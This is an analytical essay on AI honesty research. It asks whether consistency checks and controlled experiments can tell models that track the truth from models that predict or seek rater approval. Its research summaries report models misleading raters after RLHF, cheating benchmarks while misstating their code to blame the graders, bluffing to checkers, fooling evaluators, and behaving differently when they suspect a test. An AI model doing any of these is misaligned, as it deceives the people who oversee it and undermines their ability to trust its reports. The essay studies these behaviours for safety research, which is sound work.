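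The second theorem does not rule out the strategy of making dishonesty require more computation and penalizing that computation in training. The theorem covers only training methods that don't favor some capable systems over others, and a penalty on computation does favor some. Friedl and colleagues also assume that every system makes the best possible use of what it knows, which leaves out differences in how much computation systems need. Despite the word "impossibility" in the paper's title, the theorem shows only that training that meets its condition isn't guaranteed to produce an honest system, not that an honest system is unlikely.

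### Do more checks lead to honesty?

Paul Christiano had taken a more hopeful view of consistency earlier in 2021, in an exchange with another researcher. They discussed how people who don't know French could ask about French texts using a model that has learned both English and French. The people asking can check its answers about grammar and word meanings with a textbook and a dictionary. They can't check whether an author sounds sad or angry, but they can reject answers that make no sense. They can also compare the tone the model describes with the literal meaning of the sentence, or ask about the same expression in several contexts.

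Christiano argued that each check rules out some bad ways of answering. With enough checks, only a few very different ways might remain, and telling the truth could be the easiest of them to learn. This would be more likely if the model also had to tell the truth about grammar and vocabulary. He imagined adding checks until the answers looked coherent however a person investigated them, and thought honesty would then be "much more plausible".

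The other researcher expected a model trained to give plausible answers to do just that, with its remaining errors harder to spot. This researcher saw a continuous range between complete honesty and coherent answers that are often wrong, and thought a model anywhere in that range could pass the checks. Christiano doubted that the middle of the range was so easy to reach, because a model has to understand a great deal about what people mean before it can be coherent.

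They also disagreed about the evidence. The other researcher pointed to past cases in which models trained with careless raters learned to give convincing but false answers. He or she put the chance that training for plausibility would work by itself at less than 1%. Christiano replied that careless raters are also careless about coherence, and that nobody in those cases had asked several questions about the same text and compared the answers.

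Later experiments partly support the other researcher. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy one or two rules, the forecasts did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. But adjusting for one or two rules is far from the exhaustive investigation Christiano had in mind, so his view remains largely untested.

The premise about the bridge's welds is a more serious difficulty for Christiano's view. A model that understands the bridge perfectly can reason from a false premise almost as easily as from a true one, with answers that are just as coherent. To be honest, the model therefore needs more than an understanding of the subject, because its answers also have to be connected to facts that people can check.

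Both researchers accepted that a consistent answer must be correct if it follows by a known rule from simpler answers that people have confirmed. For instance, anyone who has confirmed the weight of every part of a bridge can check its total weight. One of them thought this was rare in practice, because the answers people can check usually don't determine the one they care about.

### What makes faking harder

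Testers can make faking harder by putting each question to a separate copy of the model, which can't see the others' answers. A false story usually leaves some details open, and the copies have to fill them in the same way to stay consistent. Suppose there are ten such details, each with two plausible versions, and each copy chooses the more natural version 90% of the time. Two copies will agree on any one detail 82% of the time, but they will agree on all ten only 14% of the time.

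Separating copies of a model is less effective than separating human suspects, because identical copies can follow the same rule, such as always choosing the more natural version, without communicating. They can also repair 0.70 and 0.45 to 0.625 and 0.375 this way, since each copy can consider both questions and calculate the same average.

A model that has learned to give consistent probabilities to an event and its negation may still fail a held-out check that it didn't expect. Suppose the bridge can fail only through its welds, cables or foundations. Testers ask separate copies of the model about each cause, each pair of causes and all three together. People tend to give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole, so raters might approve the following answers.

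| Failure involves | Probability |
|---|---|
| Welds | 0.25 |
| Cables | 0.20 |
| Foundations | 0.15 |
| Welds and cables | 0.04 |
| Welds and foundations | 0.03 |
| Cables and foundations | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.01 |

The probability of at least one kind of failure is the sum of the probabilities for the single causes, minus the sum for the pairs, plus the probability for all three. That comes to 0.60 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.52, but the model had given the bridge a 0.375 chance of failing. To avoid the contradiction, it would have had to plan all these answers together.

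A tester can continue in this way, using each answer to choose the next question, as a lawyer does in cross-examination. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. Twenty answers contain 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, though not all of these will have a useful logical relation. If the tester asks the follow-up questions in the same conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and adjust the new ones to fit. It is therefore better to put each question to a separate copy of the model, so that only the tester sees all the answers.

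#### Connecting answers to facts

Cross-examination can expose a perfectly coherent story only if it reaches something people can check. In one proposal from the Alignment Research Center's contest, testers would present ten nearly identical cases in which a robber puts a screen in front of the camera to show a film of the diamond. The robber moves faster each time, and in the tenth case the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it being put there. The human simulator would say that the diamond is gone in the first nine cases and safe in the tenth, while the direct translator's answers would hardly change.

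An approval-seeker could avoid the sudden change by denying the theft in the ninth case, but people can see the screen there. It could also avoid the change by admitting the theft in the tenth, which would be honest. Or it could keep the change and invent a reason for it, such as that the robber gave up on the last attempt.

But small differences can have large effects in reality. A slightly faster ball may bounce over a wall that a slower one hits. The Center found no definition of a small change under which honest answers always looked smoother than the human simulator's.

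A checkable fact can expose an error in a convincing explanation, as a recent case from software shows. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a researcher's test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark that tempts models to take forbidden shortcuts. The automatic graders marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations made this look like a fault in the graders. Comparing the explanations with the code showed that the model had misstated the numbers its solutions used, by a small amount that mattered.

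Christiano and colleagues recommend precautions for developers who have to use a powerful system before anyone has solved the problem. They would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter detects tampering. They would also use the strongest consistency checks they could find, labels from people who make different mistakes, and some data the underlying system has not seen, so that it can't predict with certainty what the evaluators can notice. They have no general recipe for writing the checks and would leave this to highly skilled people.

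### What makes faking easier

A model can keep a story consistent with little extra work if the story differs from its honest view in only one respect. For example, a model that assumes the welds are sound doesn't have to remember its earlier answers or anticipate the next question. It calculates each answer as an honest model would, with one premise changed.

This kind of cheating doesn't save computation, because the model still has to work out everything else. A penalty on computing time would therefore favour honesty slightly, but the model could gain more by telling raters what they want to hear. The cheating reporter in the vault does save computation, because it avoids using the full system's picture of the world, but it is more likely to leave contradictions that a thorough tester could find.

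Vague answers also make contradictions less likely. A model that gives the bridge a 50% to 90% chance of surviving and a 10% to 50% chance of failing has not contradicted itself, but has told the engineers very little. Testers can require a single number, as they do in most checks on forecasts. Vagueness is harder to rule out in advice or explanations, where a model can often reconcile two answers afterwards by saying that the right answer depends on the circumstances.

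An approval-seeker can stay consistent more easily if it bases its answers on one sensible person instead of the average rater. Different raters react to different wordings, and their combined judgements may fit no single view of the bridge. A careful engineer who considers the opposite question before answering will have a more coherent view. A model that predicts what this engineer would say after some thought could be consistent without working out the truth, and it would repeat the engineer's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest using raters who make different mistakes, and this may be a reason for developers to do so, since no single person's opinions would then win every rater's approval.

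### Recognizing the test

A model that can recognize a test might make its answers consistent only when someone is likely to compare them. Its test results would then be weak evidence of how it answers ordinary users.

Leading models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This figure alone doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, which also depends on how often it suspects a test in ordinary conversations. If it suspected one almost everywhere, it would have little reason to behave differently in tests.

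Suspicion also matters only if it changes what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema explains that Anthropic looked for this using tools that read a model's internal states. Awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, and in 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic reported little about whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

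Two experiments measured the effect by telling models that they were being tested. In one of the environments with a tempting shortcut, peralice added a sentence to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test of a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

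Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling an agent about an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved the results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was not. This may be compatible with peralice's test, since the sentence used there mentioned behaviour and so gave Fable 5.2 a hint about the purpose.

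Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. We would expect the opposite if the models were behaving well only for the evaluators. Hsu and Arnesen think the models may have behaved worse because they misunderstood what the tests were for.

None of these studies used consistency checks, which may be easier to disguise than other tests. A question about whether a bridge will survive an earthquake looks like any other question from an engineer, and only comparing the answer with one from another conversation reveals the test. Testers could take a real user's question and ask a separate copy of the model its negation, written in the same style. Thousands of questions about odd combinations of events would be easier to recognize as a test.

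Disguising a consistency check helps only against a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. An approval-seeker that keeps its answers consistent in every conversation would pass a disguised check as easily as an obvious one.

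## What experiment could tell approval-prediction from goodness-tracking?

When a model answers a question that people can't judge, nobody can tell whether it has given its best answer. Experimenters can imitate this situation with questions whose answers they know but the raters don't. They train a model on the raters' judgements, then grade it with the hidden answers. A failure shows up in the grades, whereas methods that use no labels can fail without anyone noticing.

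### Christiano's grid

Christiano's 2021 discussion of French texts began by proposing such an experiment. A language model trained on a lot of French must partly represent a sentence's tone to predict the next words. The experiment would test whether the model describes that tone accurately to people who know no French, if they can check only its answers about grammar and word meanings.

| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
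|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | ? |

The training data covers every cell except the last. Bilingual speakers then grade the model's answers about tone. Since the model already uses tone to predict text, wrong answers would suggest that its answers don't reflect information it has.

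Christiano expected the experiment to fail without the middle row. That row rules out answers such as "*en colère* means 'angry'" to a question about an author's mood. He gave a strong positive result about a 50% chance.

He deliberately kept the number of columns small. In the case he cared about, four columns would hold questions that people can answer quickly, with careful thought, only with exhaustive analysis, or never. That gives only three moves from one column to the next, too few for a model to learn how to make them. Experimenters could also divide the questions by reading level, training a model on texts for 8th-graders and below and testing it on texts for college students.

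In another version, a model learns both to play the board game Go and to answer questions about it in English, such as "Is this group alive or dead?" or "What are your threats?" Experimenters train it to give accurate answers to some kinds of question and merely plausible answers to one other kind, then ask Go experts to grade its answers to that last kind.

Christiano preferred domains like this to translation because a model might answer honestly about French sentences by imitating its training text, which contains many honest explanations of them and little convincing nonsense. Such imitation would not help with questions that no person can answer. He suggested a model that plays the video game StarCraft and has never read about it. He also worried, though less, that the difference between grammar and tone might not resemble the difference between questions people can and can't answer.

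He also thought that models like GPT-3 would fail for more ordinary reasons before they learned to tell people what they want to hear. Today's models are far more capable, so approval-prediction is now a more plausible explanation for a failure.

Even a clear difference between models could be hard to interpret. In one reader's hypothetical, a model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, while a model trained only for coherence does so 17% of the time. The second model might be failing to report what it knows, or it might know less, since correct answers also teach a model about tone, including what people mean by the word. Christiano would tentatively have counted this as a negative result, and would have checked whether the gap shrank with stricter checks and larger models.

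### What later experiments have tested

Several teams have since tested parts of the grid. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compares models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones. On hard test questions, the models trained on easy questions improved 70% to 100% as much as those trained on hard ones, though the benefit may decline when the gap in difficulty is large.

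Other results are less encouraging. Researchers trained reward models based on Meta's LLaMA and tested them on 69 kinds of unfamiliar examples. When the change was from English to Spanish, say, or from arithmetic to university mathematics, the models correctly judged 85% of the examples they were capable of judging. When the examples separated good answers from things that often accompany them, such as agreement with the user, the figure was 53%, about the same as guessing.

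Canavan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With an 8-billion-parameter model it did so 67% of the time, while another method reached 75% on that model.

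None of these experiments rewarded plausible answers to the held-out questions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied that kind of reward without the rest of the grid. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers about long texts and solutions to programming problems, and compared the verdicts with the correct ones. Training from human feedback did not make the model better at the tasks, but it increased the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on the texts and 18.3% on the programs.

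*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. The model can declare a program correct, which a checker cannot verify, and receive a reward of b. Or it can submit an input that reveals a bug and receive r if the checker accepts it. If the model finds a bug with probability p, its average reward for looking is p × r. With b = 1 and r = 3, bluffing gives a higher average reward if the model finds a bug less than a third of the time. No training run that started with p × r above b ended with the model always bluffing. In some runs that started with p × r slightly below b, the model also stayed honest, because it got better at finding bugs in time.

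A model's success where people can judge the answers is little evidence of how it will do where they can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about writing. Models write well even though no machine can verify good writing, because people can judge it reliably enough to train them.

### A controlled design with two models

An experiment on consistency checks needs a model trained on flawed approval, a comparable model trained on correct answers, and questions for which the experimenters know both the truth and the raters' mistakes. The bridge example can supply all of these if the experimenters write a simulator of bridges in earthquakes. They can run it thousands of times on each design to find that design's probability of survival. If the materials are invented, the models can't have read about them, which addresses Christiano's concern about translation.

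1. Train a model to predict the simulator's raw output, such as which parts break and when, and confirm that its predictions are accurate.
2. Divide the bridges into types and choose half of the types by lot. Give raters a handbook of the simulator's results for those types, and only a description for the others.
3. Ask separate groups of raters which probabilities they would approve for survival and for failure, to confirm that their judgements contradict each other for the types without a handbook.
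4. Make two copies of the model. Train one on the raters' approval and the other on the correct probabilities, using the same questions and the same amount of training. Show each question in only one framing and grade each answer by itself.
5. Ask both copies about new bridges in several framings, each in a separate conversation, and count the violations.

The lottery in step 2 is meant to keep differences in question difficulty from distorting the comparison. Questions that are hard for raters are usually hard for models too, and an honest model with limited reasoning also contradicts itself more on them. If chance decides which question types have a handbook, both groups should be about equally hard for the model. With only a few types, one group could still be harder by luck, so the experimenters should repeat the experiment with the groups swapped.

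The raters' mistakes in step 3 have to be systematic, because a model can't learn to predict random ones.

Three controls help rule out other explanations. The experimenters should give the same questions to the model from step 1, before any training on answers, with a few examples to show the format, because that model may already share the raters' framing effects. They should ask some questions twice in exactly the same words to measure how many apparent violations come from randomness. They should also include held-out checks, such as the one on failure from a cracked weld.

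*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026) shows why the comparison with a model trained on correct answers is essential. The researchers had Qwen 2.5 32B guess whether a man or a woman had written each of 400 blog posts, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They trained some copies on its correct conclusions and others on false ones, then asked them about unrelated subjects, including topics that the Chinese government censors. Several copies repeated the government's position about 14 percentage points less often than before, and the change was the same for both kinds of training. Without the copies trained on correct conclusions, the researchers might have attributed the change to the false ones.

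A third copy could test the case that interested Christiano. It would get correct answers for the types in the handbook and a reward for plausible answers about the rest. The experimenters could then add consistency checks to that reward and see whether accuracy improves along with consistency.

#### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows how the copy trained on approval should compare with the copy trained on correct answers.

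| The approval-trained copy has become | Violations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An approval-predictor | More, but only without a handbook, and in the same direction as the raters' | Lower without a handbook |
| An approval-seeker that expects checks | No more on familiar checks, possibly more on held-out ones | Lower without a handbook |
| A goodness-tracker | No more | The same |
| A worse reasoner | More with and without a handbook, in no common direction | Lower with and without a handbook |

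An approval-seeker and a goodness-tracker may both pass every consistency check, so the experiment has to distinguish them by accuracy. Outside the experiment, nobody could measure accuracy on such questions. The experiment is therefore mainly useful for finding out how often the checks alone would have led to the right verdict.

The result could depend on when in training the copies are tested. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training in which one model's judgements serve as the reward for another. On tasks with known answers, this worked about as well as training on the answers, but after prolonged training the model learned to fool its evaluator. Including a small share of questions with known correct answers largely prevented this. The experimenters should therefore test both copies at several stages of training, because the approval-trained copy might look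 like a goodness-tracker early on.

### How many questions it would take

Suppose the approval-trained copy breaks the rules in 30% of question sets without a handbook and 15% with one, while the other copy breaks them in 15% of both. The effect of interest is the difference between the two differences:

(0.30 − 0.15) − (0.15 − 0.15) = 0.15

A violation rate of q measured on n independent question sets has a variance of q(1 − q)/n, and the variances of the four rates add up. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a test at the 5% level, the experimenters need

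n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.15² ≈ 207

question sets in each of the four cells. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Both copies can answer the same questions, so 414 sets would fill all four cells. If the approval-trained copy's rate without a handbook were 22.5% instead of 30%, the effect would be half as large and each cell would need about 780 sets.

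Questions about the same bridge aren't independent. If the experimenters write ten sets about each bridge, and results for the same bridge have a correlation of 0.1, they need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many sets, or nearly 400 per cell.

The calculation also accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. Two copies trained in the same way can turn out differently, for example because they saw the questions in a different order. Testing a single pair therefore can't show that the type of training caused the difference, however many questions the copies answer. The experimenters need to train several pairs and see whether the effect recurs.

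The experiment would need many more sets if the models were better. If the approval-trained copy's rate without a handbook were 2% and the other three rates were 1%, each cell would need about 3,870 sets.

### What one test result is worth

Once experimenters know how often approval-predictors and goodness-trackers fail, they can use a test result to estimate which kind an unknown model is. Suppose the model is equally likely to be either before the test.

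| Failure rate of approval-predictors | Failure rate of goodness-trackers | Probability of an approval-predictor after a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 30% | 15% | 67% | 45% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 49.7% |

In the top row, the probability that the model is an approval-predictor is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 67% after a failure and 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.70) = 36% after a pass. The probability after a failure is the same in every row because approval-predictors always fail twice as often as goodness-trackers. A pass becomes weaker evidence further down the table because when failures are rare, both kinds of model nearly always pass.

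Passing many tests can still be evidence of goodness-tracking. An approval-predictor that fails 2% of tests has a 0.2% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row, and a goodness-tracker that fails 1% has a 4.9% chance. A model that passed them all would have about a 5% probability of being an approval-predictor. This assumes that the model is not an approval-seeker, which could pass all 300 as easily as a goodness-tracker. It also assumes that the failure rates from the experiment apply to the new model, which is doubtful if its developers trained it differently.

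### Finding out what the model believes

If the approval-trained copy gives wrong answers, it may have stopped reporting its beliefs, or training may have changed the beliefs themselves. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and true answers coincide only for systems with enough capability and information. The experimenters therefore need evidence of what the copy believes about each bridge. Researchers who build tests of honesty and lie detection have the same problem.

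One common method compares a model's answers across separate conversations. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a model first answers a question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The testers then ask about the same fact three times without that pressure. If those three answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief and count a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to collect about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. When GPT-5 reviewed the possible lies with access to the full facts, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the mistakes concerned flattery. Hinting at the user's opinion sometimes changed a model's answer at random, towards that opinion or away from it, but the original labels counted every change towards it as flattery. For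 example, if 12% of answers moved towards the user's opinion and 10% moved away, the real effect would be closer to 2% than to 12%. The same mistake could inflate the violation rates in the bridge experiment, so it needs the repeated questions as a control.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times and kept only those that the model answered correctly. This excludes questions the model doesn't know, but it can't establish what an approval-predictor believes. Such a model gives the answer it expects raters to approve in a neutral conversation too, so its answers could agree five times out of five and still not be its best estimate.

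#### Beliefs that show in other tasks

A better test is whether the model uses the knowledge when nobody asks for it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or habits. Some believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", in which the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. In new situations like this, one of the two base models acted on the belief 78% of the time and the other 60%.

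In the bridge experiment, the equivalent check is to train the copy on approval and then have it predict the simulator's raw output again, as in step 1. If those predictions imply an 80% chance of survival but its answer to raters is 70%, the copy retains the information and isn't reporting it. If the predictions now also imply 70%, the training has probably changed its underlying estimate.

Probes offer another source of evidence. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between prompts with and without Bob, and 75% on questions harder than the ones they were trained on. In Africa and Pfau's study, a probe identified the right gender in 74% of 34 persuasive but wrong guesses about bloggers.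 In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, a probe fitted before training could still detect the truth after the model had learned to bluff. The bridge experimenters could likewise fit a probe after step 1 and apply it to both copies later.

But a probe may track something that usually accompanies truth. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on cases that separated truth from the things that usually accompany it. In one test, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Every probe failed at least one of three such tests. This is a particular danger here because a probe that tracked approval instead of truth would make an approval-predictor look honest. Experimenters can use the handbook to check for this by testing the probe on types where they know that approved answers are wrong.

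Lie detectors that do well in simple tests also tend to do worse on new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors that ranked a lie above an honest answer 95% of the time for familiar kinds of lie, but only 70% to 75% of the time for others. On the models with hidden beliefs, Cooney and colleagues found that one probe's accuracy, averaged equally over lies and honest answers, fell from 85% to 52%, where guessing would score 50%. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 82%, but the researchers had favoured it by selecting examples in which the reasoning mentioned the hidden belief.

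To show that a model is lying, researchers must first detect what it believes, so their tests include only lies that some method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity. The simulated bridges reduce the problem because the experimenters put the knowledge into the model and confirmed it was there before giving the model any reason to hide it. The problem doesn't disappear entirely, because later training could still change the belief.

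Experimenters could also start with existing models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models trained to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, using 90 questions on these topics and more than 1,500 facts that belong in the answers. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, which shows that they had the knowledge. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, they did almost as well as an uncensored model. Experimenters could ask these questions in several framings and compare the consistency violations with those on uncensored topics. They would have to keep the results of repeated questions separate, because a changed answer can reflect suppressed knowledge as well as noise. The closest available comparison would be the versions that Casademunt and colleagues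 trained to be honest on unrelated subjects, which gave more true answers but still some false ones.
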